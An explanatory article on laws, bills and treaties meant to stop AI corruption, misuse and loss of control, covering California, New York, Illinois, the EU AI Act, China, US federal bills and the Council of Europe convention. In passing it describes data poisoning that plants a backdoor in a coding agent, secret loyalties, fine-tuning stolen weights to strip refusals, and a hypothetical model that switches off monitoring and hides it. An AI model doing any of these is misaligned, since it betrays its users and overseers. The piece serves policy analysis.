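# Proposed laws and treaties against the corruption and misuse of AI

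## What would a law or treaty have to prevent, and what makes it binding?

Laws and treaties against the corruption and misuse of artificial intelligence are binding rules meant to stop people from tampering with AI systems, stealing them or using them to do serious harm. Some proposals would also stop companies from building systems that nobody could control. A few rules are in force, but many more exist only as bills, draft treaties and campaign texts. Most concern general-purpose AI, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. These systems can write text, produce software and operate a computer, which makes them useful to criminals as well as to chemists and programmers.

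### How developers make a model, and where harm gets in

Engineers build such a system as a network of simple calculating units, then use a training program to adjust the strength of the connections between the units repeatedly until the network produces the right outputs. They do not write its behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. The connection strengths are numbers called *weights*, which hold what the model has learned and can be stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

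The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building an AI model. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the public internet. Corruption can start before any model exists, because anyone can post text or code online in the hope that a developer will include it in a training set. The next stage is *pre-training*, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An employee or intruder with access to the company's machines can also interfere with pre-training. This stage gives the model its broad knowledge, some of which could help someone make a weapon.

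*Compute* is the amount of calculation, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. (The speed of a chip or a data centre is measured in FLOP per second.) California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most capable models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A data centre working at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would pass that mark after a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Such a *compute threshold* appeals to legislators because, before training starts, a company can work out whether a run will cross it, while nobody can know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that better training methods keep lowering the compute a dangerous ability requires, so a fixed threshold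 covers less and less of what it was meant to cover.

After pre-training, developers refine the model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This changes how the model behaves at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to make a model helpful and to make it refuse harmful requests. A thief can use the same technique to remove the refusals or adapt the model for other purposes. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the file, through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which reportedly spent about $10,000 to transfer much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to a second model, not counting that model's pre-training.

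Finally the company builds the model into a product, usually with filters that block dangerous requests, and releases it to users, some of whom may misuse it. The company can watch for abuse and close accounts if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but if it publishes them as an *open-weight* model, it cannot recall them and users can run them unmonitored. Companies also use models internally, sometimes before release, so a failure of control could happen before any customer sees the model.

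### Corruption, misuse and loss of control

*Corruption* means changing a system, its training data or its instructions so that it serves ends its lawful operator did not accept. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the logins of engineers at an American AI company, learn how its data filters work, and fill public code collections with material designed to pass them. The company trains its next coding agent on that material. The agent then plants subtle flaws in the software it writes, but only when the surrounding code looks American. Banks, military contractors and government agencies install the flawed programs for nine months before anyone finds out.

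The story is invented, though simple versions of the technique already work. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular cue. Banerjee and Aarne regard a *secret loyalty* as the more sophisticated attack, in which the model advances somebody's interests across all kinds of situations and needs no cue. An engineer or executive might train the company's model to favour him, and the customers, perhaps even the board, would see only a product that works. A thief who retrains stolen weights to serve new interests has also corrupted a system, but only his own copy, and the original still works as before.

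*Misuse* can involve a model that works exactly as its maker intended, as when a customer with an ordinary account asks it for step-by-step help growing a dangerous pathogen. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks.

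*Loss of control* means that an AI system's own makers cannot steer or stop it. Suppose a company assigns a new model to run its research computers, and the model switches off the monitoring software because it slows the work, then conceals the change. This could happen without anyone breaking in or asking for anything harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence through the end of November 2025, judged the systems of that time too weak to escape control altogether. It also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which means that a developer can miss a dangerous ability before release.

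Proposals often fail to distinguish between corruption, misuse and loss of control, which is a problem because fault differs in each case. Corruption involves an intruder or a disloyal insider, and the developer is usually the victim. Misuse involves a customer. Loss of control may involve no wrongdoer at all, only a company that acted lawfully but misjudged what it was building. Criminal law can punish a hacker or a fraudster but can do little about an honest misjudgement, which is why proposals aimed at loss of control tend towards licences, limits and outright bans on development. A ban on large training runs, however, would not stop a customer from misusing a model that already exists. The cases can also be hard to tell apart in practice. A model with a secret loyalty would look to its operators much like a model out of control, since both work against the operator and conceal it.

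SB 53 covers corruption, misuse and loss of control in one law, but its reporting rules cover corruption least well. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include tampering with or stealing weights, harm from a model's help with a weapon, and loss of control. But theft or alteration of weights counts only where it "results in death or bodily injury", so a company that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt does not have to report it under that clause. The wording also fits data poisoning badly, because the developer unknowingly changes the weights itself by training on the poisoned data. By contrast, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if no one is injured, provided that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law does require the largest developers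 to publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights against outsiders and their own staff.

### How a statute binds

A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. To be effective, it needs a duty, a public body to oversee that duty, and a penalty. The main duty in SB 53 falls on "large frontier developers", companies that train models above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for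 the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

$1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that class, and a negligible share for the biggest. If the law deters anyone, it probably does so through publicity, or because penalties for multiple violations add up. Companies below the revenue line that train models above the compute threshold also have duties, such as reporting incidents, but the civil penalty clause covers only the large companies.

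Developers had made similar promises voluntarily before the law passed. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes risk management as largely voluntary. A company can drop a voluntary pledge when it becomes expensive. The California Legislature gave a milder reason for acting, which was that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. Its law makes a company's safety framework binding by treating a breach as a civil violation, but leaves most of the framework's content to the company. The company may even weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

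### How a treaty binds

No legislature has authority over states, so a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules. States usually sign a treaty first. If the treaty also requires ratification, a state that has only signed does not yet have to carry it out, but must refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose until the state makes clear that it will not join. Ratification binds the state to the treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. For AI, much would depend on that legislation, because the treaty puts its duties on states while private companies train most of the models.

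A ratified treaty may not yet be in force. A treaty *enters into force* on the terms it sets, commonly after a fixed number of ratifications, and some treaties also require ratification by particular kinds of state. Negotiators of a treaty on advanced AI would have good reason to include that requirement, because the treaty would achieve little without the handful of countries where the leading developers work. If a treaty sets no terms, every negotiating state must consent to be bound before it enters into force. The process can be slow. Diplomats adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

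A state can also join a treaty in part by making a *reservation*, which excludes or changes the effect of certain clauses for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's object and purpose. Those clauses are then excluded or changed in the same way for other parties in their dealings with that state. A state that never joins is not bound by a treaty's rule unless the rule has become customary law. A party can *withdraw* under the treaty's exit clause or with the consent of all parties. If there is no exit clause, it may leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. While it remains a party, it cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking the treaty.

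Whether a document is legally binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal obligations, not on its title. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not want legal duties, and the United Nations Treaty Collection cites the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development as an example. Yet the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The statements that governments have signed at AI summits since 2023 are not binding, whereas the Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that states must ratify. A summit declaration can matter politically, but a government that ignores it breaks no law unless the declaration's principles have become customary law, which happens occasionally, as it did with parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

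### Detecting a violation and responding to it

Koopmanschap and Barten describe an international agreement on AI as having three parts: rules that state what the parties commit to, an institution that applies the rules and penalises violations, and technical means of checking compliance, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. The technical part has received a lot of work. *Verification* means finding out whether a party is keeping the agreement, while *enforcement* is what others do to a party that isn't. The two are closest in a monitored data centre, where an inspector who sees a forbidden training run could have the power cut, as long as the host government lets the inspector stay. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open how others should respond.

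SB 53 lets a court penalize violations, but it creates no agency to inspect companies. The state learns of violations mainly from the companies' own reports and from employees whom the law protects against retaliation.

Arms-control specialists faced this problem long before AI. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. If the consequences are trivial, raising the chance of detection from one half to certainty adds no deterrence. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes Iklé's distinction between measures that only restore the injured country to the position it would have had without the agreement and measures that punish the violator. Restorative measures deter weakly, because a violator who is caught ends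 up no worse off than if there had been no agreement, and one who is not caught gains from the violation.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides only a weak remedy when a treaty has nothing better. After a material breach, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. If the treaty restricted dangerous AI, this would free every other state to build the same thing as the violator. Ending the treaty also would not undo the release of any model weights the violator had already published.

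## What do national laws require now, and what would pending bills add?

Nearly all binding duties on AI developers today come from national or state legislatures and from the European Union, whose regulations apply directly in its member countries. These laws mostly govern how companies test, protect and describe their models. People who steal, corrupt or misuse a model can be prosecuted under criminal laws, most of which are older than modern AI.

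### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain uses of AI, including manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, exploiting a person's age, disability or poverty, and building databases of faces scraped from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for narrow purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

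Article 15 deals directly with corruption. It covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and power supply, and requires their makers to build them to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behavior. Where appropriate, makers must work to prevent and detect *data poisoning*, which is the manipulation of training data, and *model poisoning*, which is tampering with ready-made components used in training. But the duty depends on the system's use rather than its capability. The poisoned coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case would probably fall outside Article 15, because writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even though banks and government agencies ran the flawed programs.

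Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus, a simplification package, because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026: 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

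The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut this. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the data centre in the earlier example, running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would cross it in about 28 hours. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also protect the model and the machines that hold it against intruders, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

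In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that details how companies can comply with Article 55. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the article and show by other means that they do.

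These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its new powers made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

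### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they did not, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills that followed and found that American state legislators had turned away from liability and towards lighter rules on transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks.

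California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides the safety framework and incident reports already described, it requires a developer to publish a report on the intended uses and restrictions of each new model it releases. The largest developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk in that report. They must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This is one of the few rules in force anywhere that applies to models before their release. SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

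New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Since the two laws cover largely the same companies, most will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause before the bill became law.

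Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can compare a company's actual security practice with its promises, though the company still writes those promises itself. Neither California nor New York provides for such a check.

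New York's law has the same weakness as California's reporting rule. It generally requires actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

### China

China has no single AI statute. Its main rules for general-purpose AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, which in practice is a form of prior approval.

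Regulators judge applications largely by a national standard that sets numerical tests. The company must compile at least 2,000 test questions covering about thirty kinds of risk, from political subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of a sample acceptably. A separate set contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them. The company must also sample each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful.

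These tests mainly protect the Communist Party's control over what citizens read. The data check would catch a website full of banned political writing, but it would probably miss a few hundred innocent-looking files that plant a backdoor. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a developer can run a very capable model internally without registering it.

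A different rule might cover the theft of model weights. Since November 2025, companies that operate computer networks in China have had to report the more serious security incidents within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. Whether a theft qualifies depends on how officials rate the loss. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), published by the outlet ifeng, reported that China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, the new law could close the gap for unreleased models.

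### Charging the people who misuse or tamper with a model

Most misuse of AI is already a crime under laws that don't mention AI. Someone who clones a voice to empty a bank account commits fraud, and a prosecutor does not have to prove anything about the software. Legislators have created new offences mainly where existing ones did not cover the conduct, and AI-generated sexual images are the clearest example.

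Britain's Crime and Policing legislation, which the government introduced in 2025, makes it a crime to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence is unusual because it applies to the tool itself, so police can act before anyone has made an image. Checking whether a model can produce such images may itself be illegal, so the government added a provision allowing authorised testers to do it.

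The United States has instead targeted publication. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not restrict the programs used to make the images.

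American federal law has no specific offence of corrupting an AI system, so prosecutors would usually start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 when someone tampers with a model. The Act punishes a person who intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and defines damage to include any impairment of the integrity of data or a program. That covers a hacker who breaks in and alters a model's weights, and the sentence could be up to ten years for a first offence. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 is similar.

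The charge is harder to bring against an insider. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may lawfully open a file does not break the Act's rule on access by opening it for a bad reason. An engineer with permission to train the model could still be charged with causing damage, because that clause depends on whether the company authorised the damage, not the access. But if the chief executive orders the secret loyalty, the company has arguably authorised the damage. Prosecutors would then probably turn to fraud, arguing that the company sold customers a product while hiding whose interests it served.

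The person who poisons public data may be the hardest to convict. He posts text or code on an open website, and the developer's own software collects it. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that he transmitted something to the developer's computers and intended to damage them, even though the developer chose what to collect.

Theft is simpler, because trade-secret law covers it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Economic espionage, which means stealing a secret to benefit a foreign government, carries up to 15 years in prison. Stealing a model's weights would fall under the same offences. The difficulty is catching the thief, who may never enter the United States.

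### The three federal bills

Congress has passed no law on the most capable models, but by 4 December 2026 it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What happens before release |
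|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The developer must obtain approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

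The FRONTIER Act began as the core of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision.

The July version sets requirements by developer size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and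 $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which may see unredacted records at any time. The verifier judges whether the company has reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about this.

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

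Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the main change might be to put an existing practice under rules set by Congress. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for requiring every AI company to accept independent monitors within the company.

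Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast companies' models grow in ability and require set levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, because one of its sponsors, Maloy, is a Republican. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

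None of the three would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from bills proposed earlier in the year. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper warned that the June draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it harmful on balance because of how it treated state law. The July FRONTIER Act still barred new state duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. As late as September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms while overriding state laws. By contrast, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the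 SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states can add to.

### One case under each approach

Suppose a criminal gang bribes an engineer at a large American developer and copies the weights of a model that the company sells online. The company discovers the theft within a week. Two months later the gang has trained away the model's refusals and uses it to break into the billing systems of forty hospitals. The attack costs $300 million but harms no patients.

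Under today's state laws the company would probably never have to report the incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage falls below $1 billion. California could still sue if the company had broken its published security plan. In Europe, a company that had signed the code of practice would have to report the breach within five days. The July FRONTIER Act would also have required a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to weights even if no harm follows. An early report could not undo the theft, but it would give the government most of two months to warn likely targets and look for the gang.

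The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would help less than it appears to, because an order binds the developer. The Secretary could make the company switch off its own copy, but the gang's copy would keep running. Civil penalties might matter more. If auditors found that the company had neglected its promised security for 100 days, the penalty of $1 million a day could reach $100 million for that single violation.

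Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would have come long before the theft. Examiners might well have passed this model, because its refusals and filters worked until the gang removed them. Approval would have reduced the danger only if the examiners had also tested the model without its protections, or had made good security a condition of the licence. If the gang had stolen the model before release, there would have been no approval to rely on.

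The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the company, where they would have a better chance. They would see the model before staff began using it, and because they would work in the building, they might notice that too many engineers can copy the weights. But testing what a model can do is different work from looking for a bribed employee, and the evaluators would need authority over security to act on what they noticed.

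After the attack, the hospitals would turn to liability law to recover their $300 million. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions fits a model that breaks into a hospital on its own better than one that follows a criminal's orders. A court might hold that the attack was unintended because the developer never wanted it, or that the rule does not apply because the gang acted deliberately. Without a special rule, the hospitals would have to bring an ordinary negligence suit and prove that the company's security was careless. They would also have to overcome the company's likely defence that a criminal's free choice, not its own lapse, caused the loss.

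A stricter rule would make a developer pay for any damage done with its stolen model, however careful the developer had been. If a company faced a 2 per cent chance each year of a theft that would cost others $5 billion, its expected bill would be $100 million a year, and it would have reason to spend up to that amount on security that removed the risk. The incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, which is most likely in the worst AI disasters. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that a blueprint for testing models before release also left liability unfinished, stating it only as a principle while relying on it to enforce the blueprint's other duties.

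### Should developers need approval before release?

In 2023, a bipartisan Senate framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office had already proposed licensing companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they tested models before deployment and reported incidents. According to CSIS, OpenAI also openly advocated licensing that year, before the political mood turned against regulation.

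The case for requiring approval before release is that the company gains the sales, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a serious accident or attack. A fine afterwards cannot undo that harm, and a published safety framework leaves the decision with the company that profits from the release. In a related argument, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told the Senate in a letter that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell what unreleased models can do, or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The coalition asked for mandatory standards set by government and independent evaluation before deployment. These measures could lead to a licence requirement but don't have to.

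An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compared independent verification to a crash test for cars. A car does not behave differently because it is being tested, but AI models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, as noted in the previous section. A model might therefore pass an examination and then act differently in use, and the licence would give customers unjustified confidence. This seems the most serious objection to approval, because Congress cannot create a reliable test by passing a law. The objection also applies to the alternatives, though, since a company deciding alone would rely on much the same tests.

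Critics also doubt that the government could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that an approval requirement works only to the extent that examiners have the staff and tools to assess every release, and that an overstretched office would either delay models or approve them without proper review. Delays could also cause harm if a new model would have helped hospitals or found software flaws before criminals did. But the institute also notes that the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, and that with so few, government examiners might work faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. More funding could probably solve most of the capacity problem.

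Developers pay their private verifiers and can choose lenient ones. The July FRONTIER Act tried to guard against this by licensing verifiers and requiring a yearly report to Congress on their independence. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in statute, which would quickly become outdated. Industry objected even to this lighter system, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about aggressive audits and data-sharing. A company that asks for regulation may also want rules that leave the final decision to the company. According to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it harder than it is today to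 stop a dangerous release.

Approval that applies only at release comes too late if a model escapes control, or a thief copies it, while the company is still using it internally. This is a reason to test models before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would require, and it also makes the 18-month wait for most of that bill's measures risky.

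## Which treaties already bind states on AI or on tampering with software?

National laws are hard to enforce abroad. The gang in the hospital case could keep the stolen weights on a foreign server, where California's penalties do not apply and the local police may have no duty to help. A treaty can address this by requiring countries to outlaw the same acts and help one another catch offenders. One such treaty, on computer crime, has been in force since 2004 and covers some kinds of tampering with AI. Governments have also signed a treaty on AI, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

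### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The treaty on AI is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council of Europe's ministers adopted on 17 May 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations, but China did not.

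The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, states must apply their existing human rights obligations to AI systems, from design to retirement, and the convention creates no new human rights. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that uphold the principles of human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Because of the word "maintain", a government that already has suitable laws on discrimination and data protection may not need to pass any new laws.

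The rules on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to decide who keeps a disability benefit, and the system wrongly cuts off a woman's payments. If this violated her human rights, the state would have to make sure she could get enough information about the system to contest the decision and could complain to an authority with power over the matter. These duties apply only as far as the state's other international obligations require and its legal system allows.

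Article 16, on risk management, requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. Each state must also assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed on certain uses of AI, but only on uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

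The convention barely addresses corruption. Under Article 12, states must promote reliable AI "as appropriate", with measures that "could include" security requirements. The explanatory report mentions data integrity and cybersecurity, which would cover defences against poisoned training data. But a state that required no such defences could argue that it had found them inappropriate, so a breach would be hard to prove. Article 5 may be more useful against a secret loyalty. It requires states to have measures aimed at keeping AI from undermining democratic institutions, and a model that secretly helped a president evade the courts would clearly undermine them.

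The convention exempts much of what worries people about advanced AI. It does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although other international law still applies to those activities. It also excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A thief could copy an unreleased model, or the model could escape its developer's control, before most of the convention's duties applied to it. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* described such exclusions as a usual compromise when a treaty must satisfy many nations.

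### Each state chooses how to treat private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) requires a state to address the risks from all other companies, including those that develop advanced models for sale, but lets it choose how. The state can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

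The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three such declarations. Norway and the EU will apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will do so through its AI Act, so the convention adds little to what developers in Europe must already do.

The second option could require almost nothing in practice, because the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures as meeting the duty. A government could point to the safety frameworks that companies already publish, which California's legislature found too inconsistent to rely on. The drafters expected states that chose this option to develop their approach over time, but the convention sets no deadline.

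The United States could also limit its duties through the only reservation the convention permits, which is for federal countries. If it ratified with that reservation, the convention would bind the federal government, but on matters that belong to the U.S. states, the federal government would only have to recommend the rules to them and encourage them to act.

### Reports without penalties

Each party must name at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The party must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably. It has no inspectors, and the convention sets no penalty for a breach. A party can withdraw with between three and four months' notice.

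Iklé's point about trivial consequences applies here, because better detection would not deter a government that expects nothing worse than an awkward meeting. Individuals have a stronger remedy under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Someone whose rights an AI system has violated can take any of the 46 member states to the European Court of Human Rights, whether or not the AI convention takes effect.

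### Two ratifications out of five

Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had approved the convention on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). On 15 May, the EU became the first signatory to ratify it, at a Council of Europe meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026).

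The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. Three more ratifications are needed, including at least two from member states. The Council of Europe had recorded no further ratifications by late November 2026, and the convention is not in force. Even if three suitable states had ratified it on 5 December, the waiting period would have kept it from entering into force until 1 April 2027.

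Fourteen member states, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, have signed but not yet ratified. The ratifications still needed could also come from members that have not signed, which include every EU country. China could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention by Britain or Norway, and no signature by France. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) had claimed that all three had ratified it and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. Reports of "Geneva AI Accords" concluded in March 2026 also have no reliable basis.

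### Treaties on computer crime

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, binds more than 80 states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China, Russia or India. Council of Europe records list Papua New Guinea as joining in May 2026, Seychelles in September and Kazakhstan in October.

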